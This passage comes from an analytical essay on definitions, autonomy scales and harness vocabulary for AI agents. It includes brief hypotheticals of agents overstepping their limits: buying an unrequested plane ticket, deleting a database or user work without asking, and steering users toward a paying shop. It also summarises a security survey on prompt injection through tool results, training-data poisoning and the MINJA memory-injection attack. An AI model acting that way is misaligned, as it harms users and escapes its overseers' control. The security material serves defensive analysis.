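Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.ai, blamed marketing for the confusion, telling TechCrunch that "agents" and "agentic" had a technical meaning until marketers and a few big companies took them up about a year earlier. Companies did have a commercial reason to stretch the words, but the words never had a single technical meaning. Franklin and Graesser had collected ten definitions by 1996. The popular image of an agent is older still. In a 1984 interview that Willison quotes, Steve Jobs predicted that computers would act as agents, as if "a little person inside that box" were anticipating what the user wanted. The calendar extractor also comes from a manual for programmers, not from marketing.

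Gartner (2025), a research company that advises technology buyers, calls it "agent washing" when vendors rebrand existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats scripted office tasks), without adding substantial agentic capabilities. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were "real". Its announcement doesn't explain how it told them apart, so the number is better read as one company's judgment than as a measurement. Vendors have an incentive to rebrand because customers are investing in agentic AI. In a Gartner poll of 3,412 people attending a webinar in January 2025, 61 percent said their organizations had already made significant or conservative investments in it. People who attend a Gartner webinar are probably keener on new technology than most, but they are also the people vendors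 want to reach.

Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*, reported on a survey by CB Insights of more than 40 customers of AI agents. Nearly half named reliability as a problem, and others struggled to connect the products to their existing systems. Better definitions would not have fixed either problem, but they could help buyers compare products. Lazzaro notes that vendors had begun calling many of their former "AI assistants" agents, and she argues that buyers can't compare performance figures when each vendor applies the word to something different.

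A charge of agent washing also depends on the accuser's standard. Gartner (2026) repeated the warning in May for supply chain planning software. It said true autonomous planning would mean generating plans, selecting the best one and carrying it out without human intervention, whereas most agentic features on the market interpreted questions, made recommendations or supported a conversation. Suppose a vendor sells a planning assistant whose model queries stock levels, runs a forecast, queries again and then recommends an order for a manager to approve. The assistant is plainly an agent by Willison's definition, but it falls well short of Gartner's standard for autonomous planning. A buyer who expected autonomous planning would feel misled, even if the vendor's brochure were accurate by the vendor's own definition.

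## Is a system either an agent or not, or is it a matter of degree?

A yes-or-no label poorly describes a planning assistant that queries stock levels and recommends an order, because it does some of what people expect of an agent and leaves the rest to a manager. In a 2024 post on X, which Bent quotes, Andrew Ng described "a gray zone" between a model prompted once, which is not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps from high-level instructions, which clearly is. He suggested the adjective "agentic", which allows for degrees, so that developers could stop arguing about which systems count as agents.

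Researchers had been using "agentic" this way for at least a year. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree and listed characteristics that make a system more agentic. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports that later writers increasingly preferred "agentic" because "agent" was ambiguous.

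"Agentic" is vague too. A self-driving car does more without supervision than a chatbot but handles fewer kinds of task, so which of them is more agentic depends on what is being measured.

### What the scales measure

Chan and colleagues used the example of a literature review to illustrate their idea. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the web by itself, as OpenAI's WebGPT could to some extent. The person no longer specifies which papers are relevant, and may not be able to. The researchers wanted to anticipate harms, and chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also insisted that a system's agency does not reduce people's responsibility.

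*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, considers who should prevent such harms. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company that deployed the system, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. The paper proposes baseline safety practices for these parties and measures agenticness by how well a system can pursue complex goals with little supervision.

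*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) is about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. It groups the factors that make a system more agentic under existing definitions, and does not propose a new one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is meant to help policymakers fit their oversight to different kinds of agent.

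| Framework | Dimensions | Purpose |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (affecting the world with no human in between), goal-directedness, long-term planning | Anticipating harms |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | Assigning responsibilities and safety practices |
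| Kapoor and colleagues | Environment and goals, user interface and supervision, system design | Clarifying what agent benchmarks should test |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy (causal impact on the environment), goal complexity, generality | Matching oversight to the type of agent |

All four frameworks include independence from people and the pursuit of goals, but they differ on the rest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a dimension of agency, while Shavit and colleagues call it a separate concept. Yet their "goal complexity" includes the range of goals a system can achieve. In one of their examples, a system that answers questions about programming and law scores higher than a program that only sorts the same questions by subject. The first system has broader abilities, but it doesn't act on the world any more than the second does.

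Chan and colleagues separate agency from autonomy. They describe many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Since Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, they should instead say that these robots have a little agency.

Kapoor's third cluster concerns how a developer builds the system. Tool use, planning and letting the model control the order of steps all make a system more agentic, but they don't necessarily make it more capable. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They compared elaborate agent designs with a simple program that called the same model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. The best elaborate design was not significantly more accurate than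 the simple program, and one design cost over 50 times as much. The test used 2024 models on short problems, so it is weak evidence about the long tasks that current systems attempt.

None of the four frameworks has a dimension for loyalty, although acting on another's behalf is one of the ordinary meanings of "agent". Bent reports that Richard Whitt proposed one in 2024 called "agentiality", the degree to which a system has real authority to represent its user. A shopping assistant could score high on every dimension in the table while steering its user toward whichever shop pays the assistant's vendor most.

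### Scales still need a cutoff

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, uses Chan's four characteristics and includes systems that show a combination of them "to some significant degree". Of the systems included, 19.4 percent had a disclosed formal safety policy. A looser reading of "significant" would change that percentage even if no company changed its behavior.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set a threshold for agency, though not quite consistently. They write that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent, but level zero of their efficacy scale is "an AI agent" that can only observe.

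*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) deliberately keeps the yes-or-no test. It requires five elements, each at least partly present, and a system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. It treats the form of agency as a separate question, so a system that acts only on command can still be an agent. This separation is sensible because the cutoff settles which systems are under discussion, and each can then be described in as much detail as the purpose demands.

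### Bent's requirements and dimensions

Bent also combines a cutoff with scales. She starts from two papers at the same AI conference with "agents" in their titles. The agents in one are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other use reinforcement learning to learn to play hide and seek and find treasure. She proposes three minimum requirements that would apply to both kinds of system.

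The first requirement is environmental impact. The system must be able to make meaningful, persistent changes to its environment that an observer or another part of the system can detect. The second is goal-directed behavior, which means pursuing objectives through multi-step planning and adapting to circumstances. The third is state awareness, which means maintaining a representation of the environment that persists between interactions and influences the system's decisions. Basic chatbots and classifiers do not meet these requirements.

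A language model on its own fails as well, because it retains nothing between calls. Bent treats models with tools as borderline cases that depend on the details. The coding assistant that repaired auth.ts seems to pass, since it changed a file, chose its edits based on the test results and worked from a transcript that grew with each call. Its state clearly persists if "interactions" means model calls. If the word means sessions, persistence depends on whether the model saved any notes, because the next session starts without the transcript.

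Systems that pass get a level on each of five dimensions. Bent describes the levels through examples, many of them hypothetical.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Environmental interaction | A robotic arm picks up parts from fixed locations | A delivery robot steers around obstacles | A household robot cooks, choosing utensils for each recipe |
| Goal-directed behavior | An inventory system reorganizes part of a warehouse as stock changes | A project assistant balances deadlines, workload and resources | A teaching system turns "develop critical thinking skills" into its own concrete plans |
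| Temporal coherence | A smart home remembers recent temperature preferences | An assistant tracks tasks across conversations | A research system connects new results with failures from months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier improves only through periodic retraining | A quality inspector adapts to new product variations | A traffic system transfers strategies between districts |
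| Autonomy | A trading program follows preset fallbacks when markets turn volatile | A drone adjusts its path for weather and switches inspection methods when a sensor fails | A factory controller devises responses to new combinations of failures |

For Bent, autonomy is mainly about coping with errors and surprises without help. Learning improves later performance, whereas autonomy keeps the system working now.

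She rates a standard robot vacuum at the threshold level for environmental interaction, because it has only basic sensors, and for goals, because it has a single objective. She rates it intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it can avoid obstacles and return to its charger. Learning is its weakest dimension.

Bent's second example is a personal assistant that manages a calendar, plans trips and makes phone calls. She rates it at the intermediate level on four dimensions and at the threshold level on learning, since it can update a user's preferences from feedback but does little other learning while it runs. She calls the ratings "purely illustrative".

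### Does the framework hold together?

Bent's framework is inconsistent about learning. She excludes static expert systems, which apply fixed rules to a specialist problem, partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of her three requirements. She also says these systems lack environmental interaction, which is a fair reason to exclude one that only gives advice. Suppose, however, that a static expert system runs a chemical plant, tracking the plant's state, planning a sequence of valve changes and revising the plan as pressure readings come in. It meets all three requirements for an agent, but Bent's objection that expert systems cannot learn would still exclude it.

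Bent counts the vacuum as an agent, although she describes it as unable to improve with experience. Her lowest level of learning involves at least some updating of parameters, and she doesn't state which level the vacuum reaches. Failure to learn should not disqualify a system, so her learning scale needs a zero, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales have.

The dimensions also overlap, as Bent acknowledges. A system that remembers more can model its environment better and learn more from its past, so adding one memory feature may raise three scores. Five high scores are therefore weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be.

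Bent answers four objections to her framework. One is that a strict definition might stifle creativity and exclude promising work, which is why some researchers, among whom she counts Ng, prefer a broad one. She replies that the word "agent" is now so broad that it hinders discussion, and that graded dimensions keep some of the flexibility. Another objection is that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems. She replies that researchers can add more. She also says that her framework does not reduce agenticness to a binary property, but this overlooks her own minimum requirements, which sort systems into agents and non-agents.

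The other two objections are practical. Nobody can impose a vocabulary on a decentralized field, and established habits are hard to change. Bent asks researchers to state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree, and expects them to adopt the framework voluntarily if it proves useful. This request is modest and sensible. Her claim that ambiguity does more harm than changing the vocabulary would is harder to assess, because she documents conflicting definitions but doesn't measure the harm from either.

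Lassiter and Bent supply some of the measurement that the original framework lacked. Their 2026 survey sorts existing metrics and benchmarks under the five dimensions, and they introduce a public online collection of them, the Agent Compendium. For environmental interaction, one metric scores how efficiently an agent finds its way to a goal over N attempts:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that reaches its goal by walking 20 meters when the shortest route is 10 meters scores 0.5 for that attempt. Another metric, the loop rate, detects when an agent repeats actions or states. It is 1 minus the ratio of distinct actions or states to total steps, so ten steps with four distinct actions give 0.6.

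These numbers are more precise than "intermediate", but they mostly measure how well an agent performs. An agent that takes a long route is worse at navigation but not obviously less of an agent. Shavit and colleagues deliberately separate agenticness from performance. The survey also lists cost per completed task under learning and adaptation, although a system that never learns can be cheap to run.

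The two papers also differ on the cutoff. The survey lists reactive architectures, which follow condition-action rules without an internal model of the world, as a common type of agent architecture. Bent's 2025 requirements exclude purely reactive systems. A researcher who uses the compendium to choose a test could therefore test a system that the framework behind it does not count as an agent.

### Scales of autonomy alone

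Other researchers grade only autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls the flow of the program, adapting an earlier scale by Roucher and colleagues. At the first level, the program just prints the model's output. At the second, the output selects one of two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, the output selects a function and its inputs, as in a single tool call. At the fourth, it determines whether the program's loop continues and which step comes next. At the fifth, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

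The complaint program that classifies an email and then drafts a reply would be at the second level if the classification determines the kind of reply. A coding assistant is at the fourth level or above. Mitchell and colleagues built the scale to support their argument that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that developers should not build systems at the top level.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from a system's capability. To show this, they take one hypothetical agent through all the levels. Its model can operate a computer, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. At each level, the user makes the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative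 AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds | Products that Feng and colleagues placed here in June 2025 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, divides the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time | OpenAI Operator |
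| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, stopping only for login details, problems it cannot solve and actions that need approval | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, while the user can read its log or switch it off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

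The difference between neighboring levels can be small. Before writing the report, the Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while the Level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user only to approve or reject that choice.

Sam Altman's definition required agents to work independently, yet Feng and colleagues put Operator, OpenAI's first agent, at the second-lowest level of independence in the table. Both descriptions can be true, because Operator clicked through websites by itself but let the user take control at any moment.

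A developer can make most of these changes in the harness and the user interface. They are most dependable when the harness enforces them, for example by blocking a command until the user approves it. If the developer only adds "consult the user before important decisions" to the system prompt, the level of autonomy also depends on which decisions the model treats as important. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since it can be hard to tell in advance which actions are consequential. Users can change the level too. Someone who switches Claude Code from manual to automatic mode gets a more autonomous system with the same model.

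The two scales can classify the same system differently. In the economics example, the Level 4 and Level 5 versions both write and run their own analysis code, which matches the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but only the Level 4 version stops for approvals. Mitchell and colleagues might answer that a required approval keeps that version below their top level, because they define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". But then a reader has to check the program's permissions as well as its flow to determine the level.

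A scale based on the user's role is practical because it describes what the user is supposed to do. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, described by Lassiter and Bent, some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to type a prompt because they did not know how far the agent would go. A description such as "You approve each purchase" would help these users more than "the model controls iteration".

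### A profile or a single level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each system on four separate scales that run from 0 to 5, and they call the result an agentic profile.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
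| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy. But AlphaGo, which chooses its own moves, can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude with tools can operate a computer and handle many kinds of task. A regulator who saw only their autonomy level would have no reason to treat them differently.

Averaging the four scores also loses information. Claude would get 3.25 and the Waymo car 3.5, nearly the same score, even though Claude can do many things on a computer and the car can do one dangerous thing on a road. The average also has no clear meaning, because the levels are only ranks. Nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 on generality is as large as the same step on efficacy.

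The separate scores matter because each informs a different decision. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, autonomy indicates how closely people need to monitor a system, and efficacy indicates how strong the safeguards should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to verify that the system is doing what people want. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency for a similar reason. A program that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency, while a system with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Restricting tools reduces agency and requiring approvals reduces autonomy, so a single score for "how agentic" a system is would not be enough for a developer to choose between them.

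But a profile can blend different things within one dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work out efficacy from a grid of impact and environment, and the grid follows a simple rule. Let i be 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and let e be 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. Then:

Efficacy = i + e

Systems that only observe score 0. Complete control of a simulation and limited control of physical machinery both score 3, though only the machinery can injure anyone. The paper presents the grid as initial guidance whose weights may need adjusting.

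The environment categories also leave out direct digital action. "Mediated" means that people carry out the system's suggestions, and "physical" means that the system handles tangible objects. A coding assistant that deletes a company's database without asking fits neither category, nor is it acting in a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the environment of Claude's computer use as primarily mediated, with some capacity to act more directly. But current agents mostly work on files, accounts and websites, so direct digital action is their main case and deserves its own category.

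A profile also cannot rank two systems when each scores higher than the other on some dimension. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Anyone deciding which needs stricter review must first decide which dimension matters more. A profile at least makes that choice visible, whereas a single level hides it in the scoring.

### Would two people give the same score?

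If two competent people read the same description of a system and choose different levels, the score tells a buyer more about the rater than about the system. The usual test is to have several people rate the same systems independently and then calculate how far they agree beyond chance. One common measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of systems on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 30 of 50 systems and would be expected to agree on 10 by chance, then κ = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

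Neither Bent nor Feng and colleagues report testing whether different raters agree when using their scales. Bent calls for quantitative metrics, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that more work is needed to measure their dimensions consistently. Until someone publishes agreement figures for a scale, its ratings are best read as one expert's informed description.

A second rater might well disagree with Bent on two of her ratings. She gives the characters in Smallville, a simulated town run by language models, an intermediate level for learning, although she notes that the Smallville paper specifies no advanced learning mechanism beyond storing and retrieving memories. The personal assistant she rates also stores information it gathers about its user, but gets only the threshold level. She may have good reasons for the difference, but the level descriptions don't make them clear.

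Feng and colleagues sketch a procedure called assisted evaluation, which relies less on judgment. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it counts as Level 5. If not, a person or another AI system gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passes. The evaluators assign the level from a log of the help it needed. Two teams that use the same tasks and pass mark would probably reach similar results.

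However, this procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on its capability. Feng and colleagues had argued that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The test would place a capable agent at Level 5 if it finished easy tasks when no one answered, even if its designer intended it to consult the user. An agent built to run without any user could fail hard tasks and be placed lower. Raising the pass mark from 70 to 90 percent could also move an unchanged agent from Level 5 to Level 4.

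## Which architectural parts do the proposed vocabularies separate?

*A name for the things that AI companies are building*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the word "neuro-scaffold" for systems in which a program feeds a model's output back into the model. It defines the word purely by software design, so even people who disagree about how autonomous a product is can settle whether it qualifies more or less by inspecting its code.

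Other writers have proposed their own names for the parts of an agent, but these names refer to different kinds of things. Some lists name programs, others name abilities, and one security survey names the places where an attacker can get in.

### Lists of abilities

Weng (2023), in a blog post, described the language model as the agent's "brain" and added planning, memory and tool use. Planning includes splitting a task into subgoals and reviewing past actions. Memory includes what the model picks up from its current input and a long-term store outside the model. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, proposed four modules: profile, memory, planning and action. The profile gives the agent a role and influences its memory and planning. These three modules influence the action module, which turns decisions into specific outputs. *From Language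 to Action* (2025) described this four-module architecture as widely adopted.

Weng's examples of planning show that an ability doesn't have to be contained in one program. A developer can tell the model to think step by step, and then the plan is part of the model's output. In Tree of Thoughts, the system generates several candidate thoughts at each step and searches through them. In LLM+P, the model translates the problem into a formal planning language, a conventional planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back into ordinary language. Someone who hears that an agent "has a planning module" can't tell whether that means a prompt, a search procedure or a separate planner.

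Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, also divides agents by what they do. Foster contrasts a stateless model with an agent, which embeds such a model in a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. An agent has four elements, written (G, Π, M, E):

- G is the goal, which may be incomplete or change over time.
- Π is the policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs.
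- M is memory that persists across interactions.
- E is the environment interface, meaning the available actions and observations.

A language model alone does not meet this definition because it has no M and pursues no goal across interactions. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired state, does not meet it either, because its developer fixed its policy in advance.

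Foster leaves authority out of the four elements because authority is a relationship between the agent and the principal it works for. An agent that can delete a database might not be authorized to do so for every goal. A permission rule doesn't capture this, because it may allow deletions in general even though the user agreed only to the deletion of temporary files.

### The loop in code

The following pseudocode shows a basic agent, using the terms model, scaffolding, harness and tool as earlier.

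```
1  context = instructions + tool_descriptions + task   # scaffolding, plus the task
2  context = context + load_notes()                    # long-term memory
3  repeat at most 50 times:                            # harness: loop and limit
4      output = model(context)                         # model
5      if output has no tool call: return output       # harness: stopping rule
6      if permitted(output.tool_call):                 # harness: permission check
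7          result = run_tool(output.tool_call)         # tool, started by the harness
8      else: result = "refused"                        # harness
9      context = select(context + output + result)     # scaffolding rule, harness code
```

The coding assistant that repaired auth.ts ran line 4, the only line that uses the trained network, four times. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes this line as y = LMₘ(c), where c is the context and y is the output. The paper treats a single model call with no external action as a "degenerate" case of an agent, so even a plain chatbot counts as one.

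The LessWrong post is stricter. A neuro-scaffold has a "neural core", which maps prompts to responses, and a "scaffold", a non-trivial conventional program that maps responses to new prompts. The two must be able to alternate without a person in between:

neural core → scaffold → neural core → scaffold

In the pseudocode, the output of line 9 becomes the input to line 4. An ordinary chat window does not qualify, because the program passes each response to the user and waits. Features that only modify prompts or responses, such as system prompts and stored memories, also do not qualify unless they trigger another model call. An expert system that calls itself is excluded because it has no neural core.

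The alternation does not depend on who chooses the next step. A fixed workflow in which one call drafts a document and another translates it is therefore a neuro-scaffold, although Anthropic would not call it an agent. The post is less convincing when it lists every reasoning model on the market as a probable neuro-scaffold, because a reasoning model can write out its intermediate steps within one call, without an outside program composing new prompts. The software that generates the text feeds each new word back into the network, but if that counted, every chatbot would also qualify.

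Readers of the post mostly liked the idea of a shared term but argued about the name. One objected that "neuro-scaffold" suggests a scaffold made of neural material, but it means a neural network with a scaffold around it. Another thought "scaffold" implied something temporary. A third had mostly seen "harness" used in the software industry, and that word has since spread.

Hugging Face's glossary keeps both "scaffolding" and "harness", but doesn't clearly separate them at line 9. It puts context management under scaffolding and also says that the harness actively manages the context throughout a run. Both descriptions fit, because someone writes a rule for what to keep and a program applies it. The glossary says the distinction matters most when developers need to think about the two separately, as in training. During training, the harness runs many loops in parallel and feeds the results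 back to update the model, while the scaffolding shapes what the model learns. A badly designed context may then require retraining the model, whereas in a finished product the developer can change the text and redeploy.

Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the program that then executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) drops this distinction and calls the whole layer around the model the harness, because in practice the harness keeps rebuilding or extending the scaffold's contents during a run. The single term suits a record of what was running, but it is less helpful to someone who has changed one sentence of the instructions and wants to say that the loop stayed the same.

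### Layers that an attacker can cross

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six components: the foundation model, planning and reasoning, memory, tool execution, the interface to other agents, and "orchestration and environment". But it classifies attacks by seven layers that only partly match these components: foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, multi-agent coordination, ecosystem and governance. The ecosystem layer covers the packages, model files and outside tool servers that a developer installs, and the governance layer covers logs and accountability.

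Two attack surfaces belong to different layers if someone monitoring one boundary can't detect an attack on the other without extra instruments, and if the defenses that work on one are structurally inapplicable to the other. Chu separates the foundation and cognitive layers even though they use the same network weights. Poisoned training data changes the weights, while a false premise inserted into the model's reasoning corrupts the current plan without changing them. Chu accepts that the layers are a way to locate security controls and don't have to be separate pieces of software.

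Chu also offers a proof that defenses do not transfer between layers. Let Rᵢ be the material in which attacks on layer i appear, such as stored memories or tool results. Suppose that a defense d reads only Rᵢ, an attack a places its payload only in Rⱼ, and Rᵢ and Rⱼ share nothing. Then:

Pr[d detects a] = the probability of detection without d

This follows almost immediately, since d never receives any trace of a. The assumption that real attacks stay within one layer is doubtful. A malicious instruction on a web page enters as a tool result, but line 9 copies it into the context, where a monitor of the model's reasoning could also detect it. Chu describes this flow as the cause of every tool-layer attack in the survey, because the system treats a tool's output as if it came from someone with authority. The proof is a good reason not to rely on a single filter, but it doesn't show that a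 filter elsewhere would miss a typical attack.

### One part, several names

The table matches the six vocabularies to the parts in the pseudocode. Planning has its own row because four of the vocabularies cover it, although the loop has no separate line for it.

| Part | Hugging Face | Neuro-scaffold post | Weng | Wang and colleagues | Chu | Foster |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Trained network | Model | Neural core | Brain | Language model | Foundation model | Foundation model, which supports the policy generator |
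| Program that runs the loop | Harness | Scaffold | No separate term | No separate term | Orchestration and environment | Control loop |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Scaffolding | No separate term | No separate term | Partly the profile | No separate term | Partly the goal |
| Planning | No separate term | No separate term | Planning | Planning | Planning and reasoning | Policy generator |
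| Stored information | Long-term memory | Data the scaffold stores | Long-term memory | Memory | Memory | Memory |
| Means of acting | Tools | Programs the scaffold calls | Tool use | Action | Tool execution | Environment interface |

Neither 2023 list has a word for the harness, which is what most writers now call the program that runs the loop. A reader using either list could describe what the agent remembers and plans, but would have no name for the code that carried out a deletion.

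The opposite problem, one word for several parts, is worst for "scaffold", "harness" and "orchestration". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses and identifies seven subsystems: the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, orchestration, and extensions. It treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms, but when it needs a distinction, it uses "scaffold" for structural code such as the loop and "harness" for the finished program that contains it. Hugging Face uses "harness" for the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions around it, so "we changed the scaffold" could mean a new loop to one reader and a new prompt to another.

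de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tried to fix the word with four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A harness must:

- run a loop in which observations influence the next action
- let the model change an external environment as well as read it
- choose what enters the context according to the content of the task
- have at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates

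*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness much more loosely, as all code and configuration outside the model. This includes the choice of model, so switching models would change the harness.

| Source | Scaffold or scaffolding | Harness | Orchestration or orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hugging Face | Instructions, tool descriptions, parsing of responses, context rules | Narrowly, the program that runs the loop. Broadly, everything except the model | A controller that manages whole agents |
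| Neuro-scaffold post | The program that turns responses into new prompts | Not defined | Not defined |
| Barbaste and colleagues | Structural code such as the loop | Everything except the model | Orchestration coordinates sub-agents. An orchestrator sits above one or more harnesses |
| Gertler and colleagues | Merged into the harness | Everything between the model and its environment | Dividing a task, ordering actions and deciding when to stop |
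| de Macedo | Not defined | A running system that meets four conditions | A fixed sequence of steps |
| *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* | Not defined | Everything except the model, plus the choice of model | The control flow of the loop, including sub-agents |
| Chu | Not defined | Not defined | Infrastructure between the agent and the world, such as tool servers and containers |

De Macedo and Hugging Face use "orchestrator" in nearly opposite ways. For de Macedo, an orchestrator follows a fixed path, which is why it is not a harness. For Hugging Face, it can be an agent whose model chooses which other agents to call. A buyer who reads that a product "includes an orchestrator" would need to ask whether a programmer or a model determines the next step.

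"Harness" also has an older meaning in testing. An evaluation harness, such as the one for the coding benchmark SWE-bench, runs an agent on a set of tasks and scores the results. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent, from an agent harness, which wraps a model.

Strict conditions can exclude systems that the field calls harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent is a research program of about 100 lines with one tool, limits on cost and steps, and a history that only grows. Barbaste and colleagues say they adopt the core of de Macedo's definition, and they count Mini-SWE-Agent among their eleven harnesses. But it should fail de Macedo's third condition, because it never selects context by content. De Macedo's paper is also inconsistent on this point, since it accepts a minimal loop that only reruns the tests at each step as an "embryonic" harness. The third condition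 is better treated as a measure of quality than as a requirement.

### Can one part be replaced while the others stay fixed?

A practical test of a boundary is whether someone can replace the part on one side without changing the other. The boundary between model and harness often passes this test. Hugging Face reports that Hermes Agent and Google's Antigravity CLI accept any model. To switch models, the user changes only line 4 of the pseudocode. Whole harnesses can be interchangeable too. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, itself a coding harness, can now run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as its backend.

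But a replacement may run and still not work as well. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train some models further with particular harnesses, so the weights come to reflect one harness's tools and formats. Changing the harness can then alter the model's performance even though the weights stay the same, so a description of the system has to name both the model and the harness.

The scaffolding passes the test when it is text in a file, because a developer can rewrite line 1 without changing the loop. It fails when the rule for selecting context is written into the harness's code. Developers also move material across this boundary. Barbaste and colleagues compared successive versions of eight harnesses over one quarter and found that rules about behavior had moved from prompts into configuration. Moving "ask before deleting files" into configuration can let the harness enforce it,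 whereas the model might not follow it as a prompt instruction.

Planning usually cannot be replaced separately from the model, because the model writes the plan. LLM+P is an exception, since its conventional planner is a separate program that could be swapped. Chu's cognitive layer cannot be replaced separately either, for the same reason, but it still gives defenders a reason to check plans as well as weights. Asking whether a part can be replaced helps engineers who need to know what they can change, but it is a poor way to decide where to look for an attack.

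Gertler and colleagues use a broader test. They keep a component if it recurs across systems, corresponds to a separate mechanism or point of failure, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. The resulting eight components include separate ones for sandboxing and permissions. A sandbox sets the technical limits on what a process can reach, and permissions determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking. Permissions have failed if an agent deletes the user's work inside an intact sandbox, whereas no approval rule can contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. If a vendor reports only a single "security layer", the buyer can't tell which failure to worry about.

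### Cases that cross the boundaries

**Memory reached through a tool.** In the pseudocode, line 2 loads notes automatically. If the model can also request a search of those notes, that request passes through lines 4 to 7 like any other tool call. Weng would call the notes long-term memory in both cases. The store is a separate part because replacing the notes file with a database would leave the rest of the system unchanged. A clear description gives both the store and what decides when to read it, as in "notes in a database, which the model searches through a tool". Security is a reason to keep "memory" as a category however the notes are read. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, in which attackers planted records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2 percent.

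**A sub-agent called as a tool.** Hugging Face distinguishes a sub-agent from a tool because a sub-agent can itself reason, use tools and call further sub-agents. But the caller only sends a request and receives a result. A developer could replace a research sub-agent with an ordinary search function that returns the same kind of text without changing the caller's loop. The sub-agent therefore has the interface of a tool, although it is built as an agent. Hugging Face says the caller doesn't need to know how a sub-agent works internally. That is fine for the programmer connecting the two, but a person approving the call does need to know, because a single approval may set off dozens of actions.

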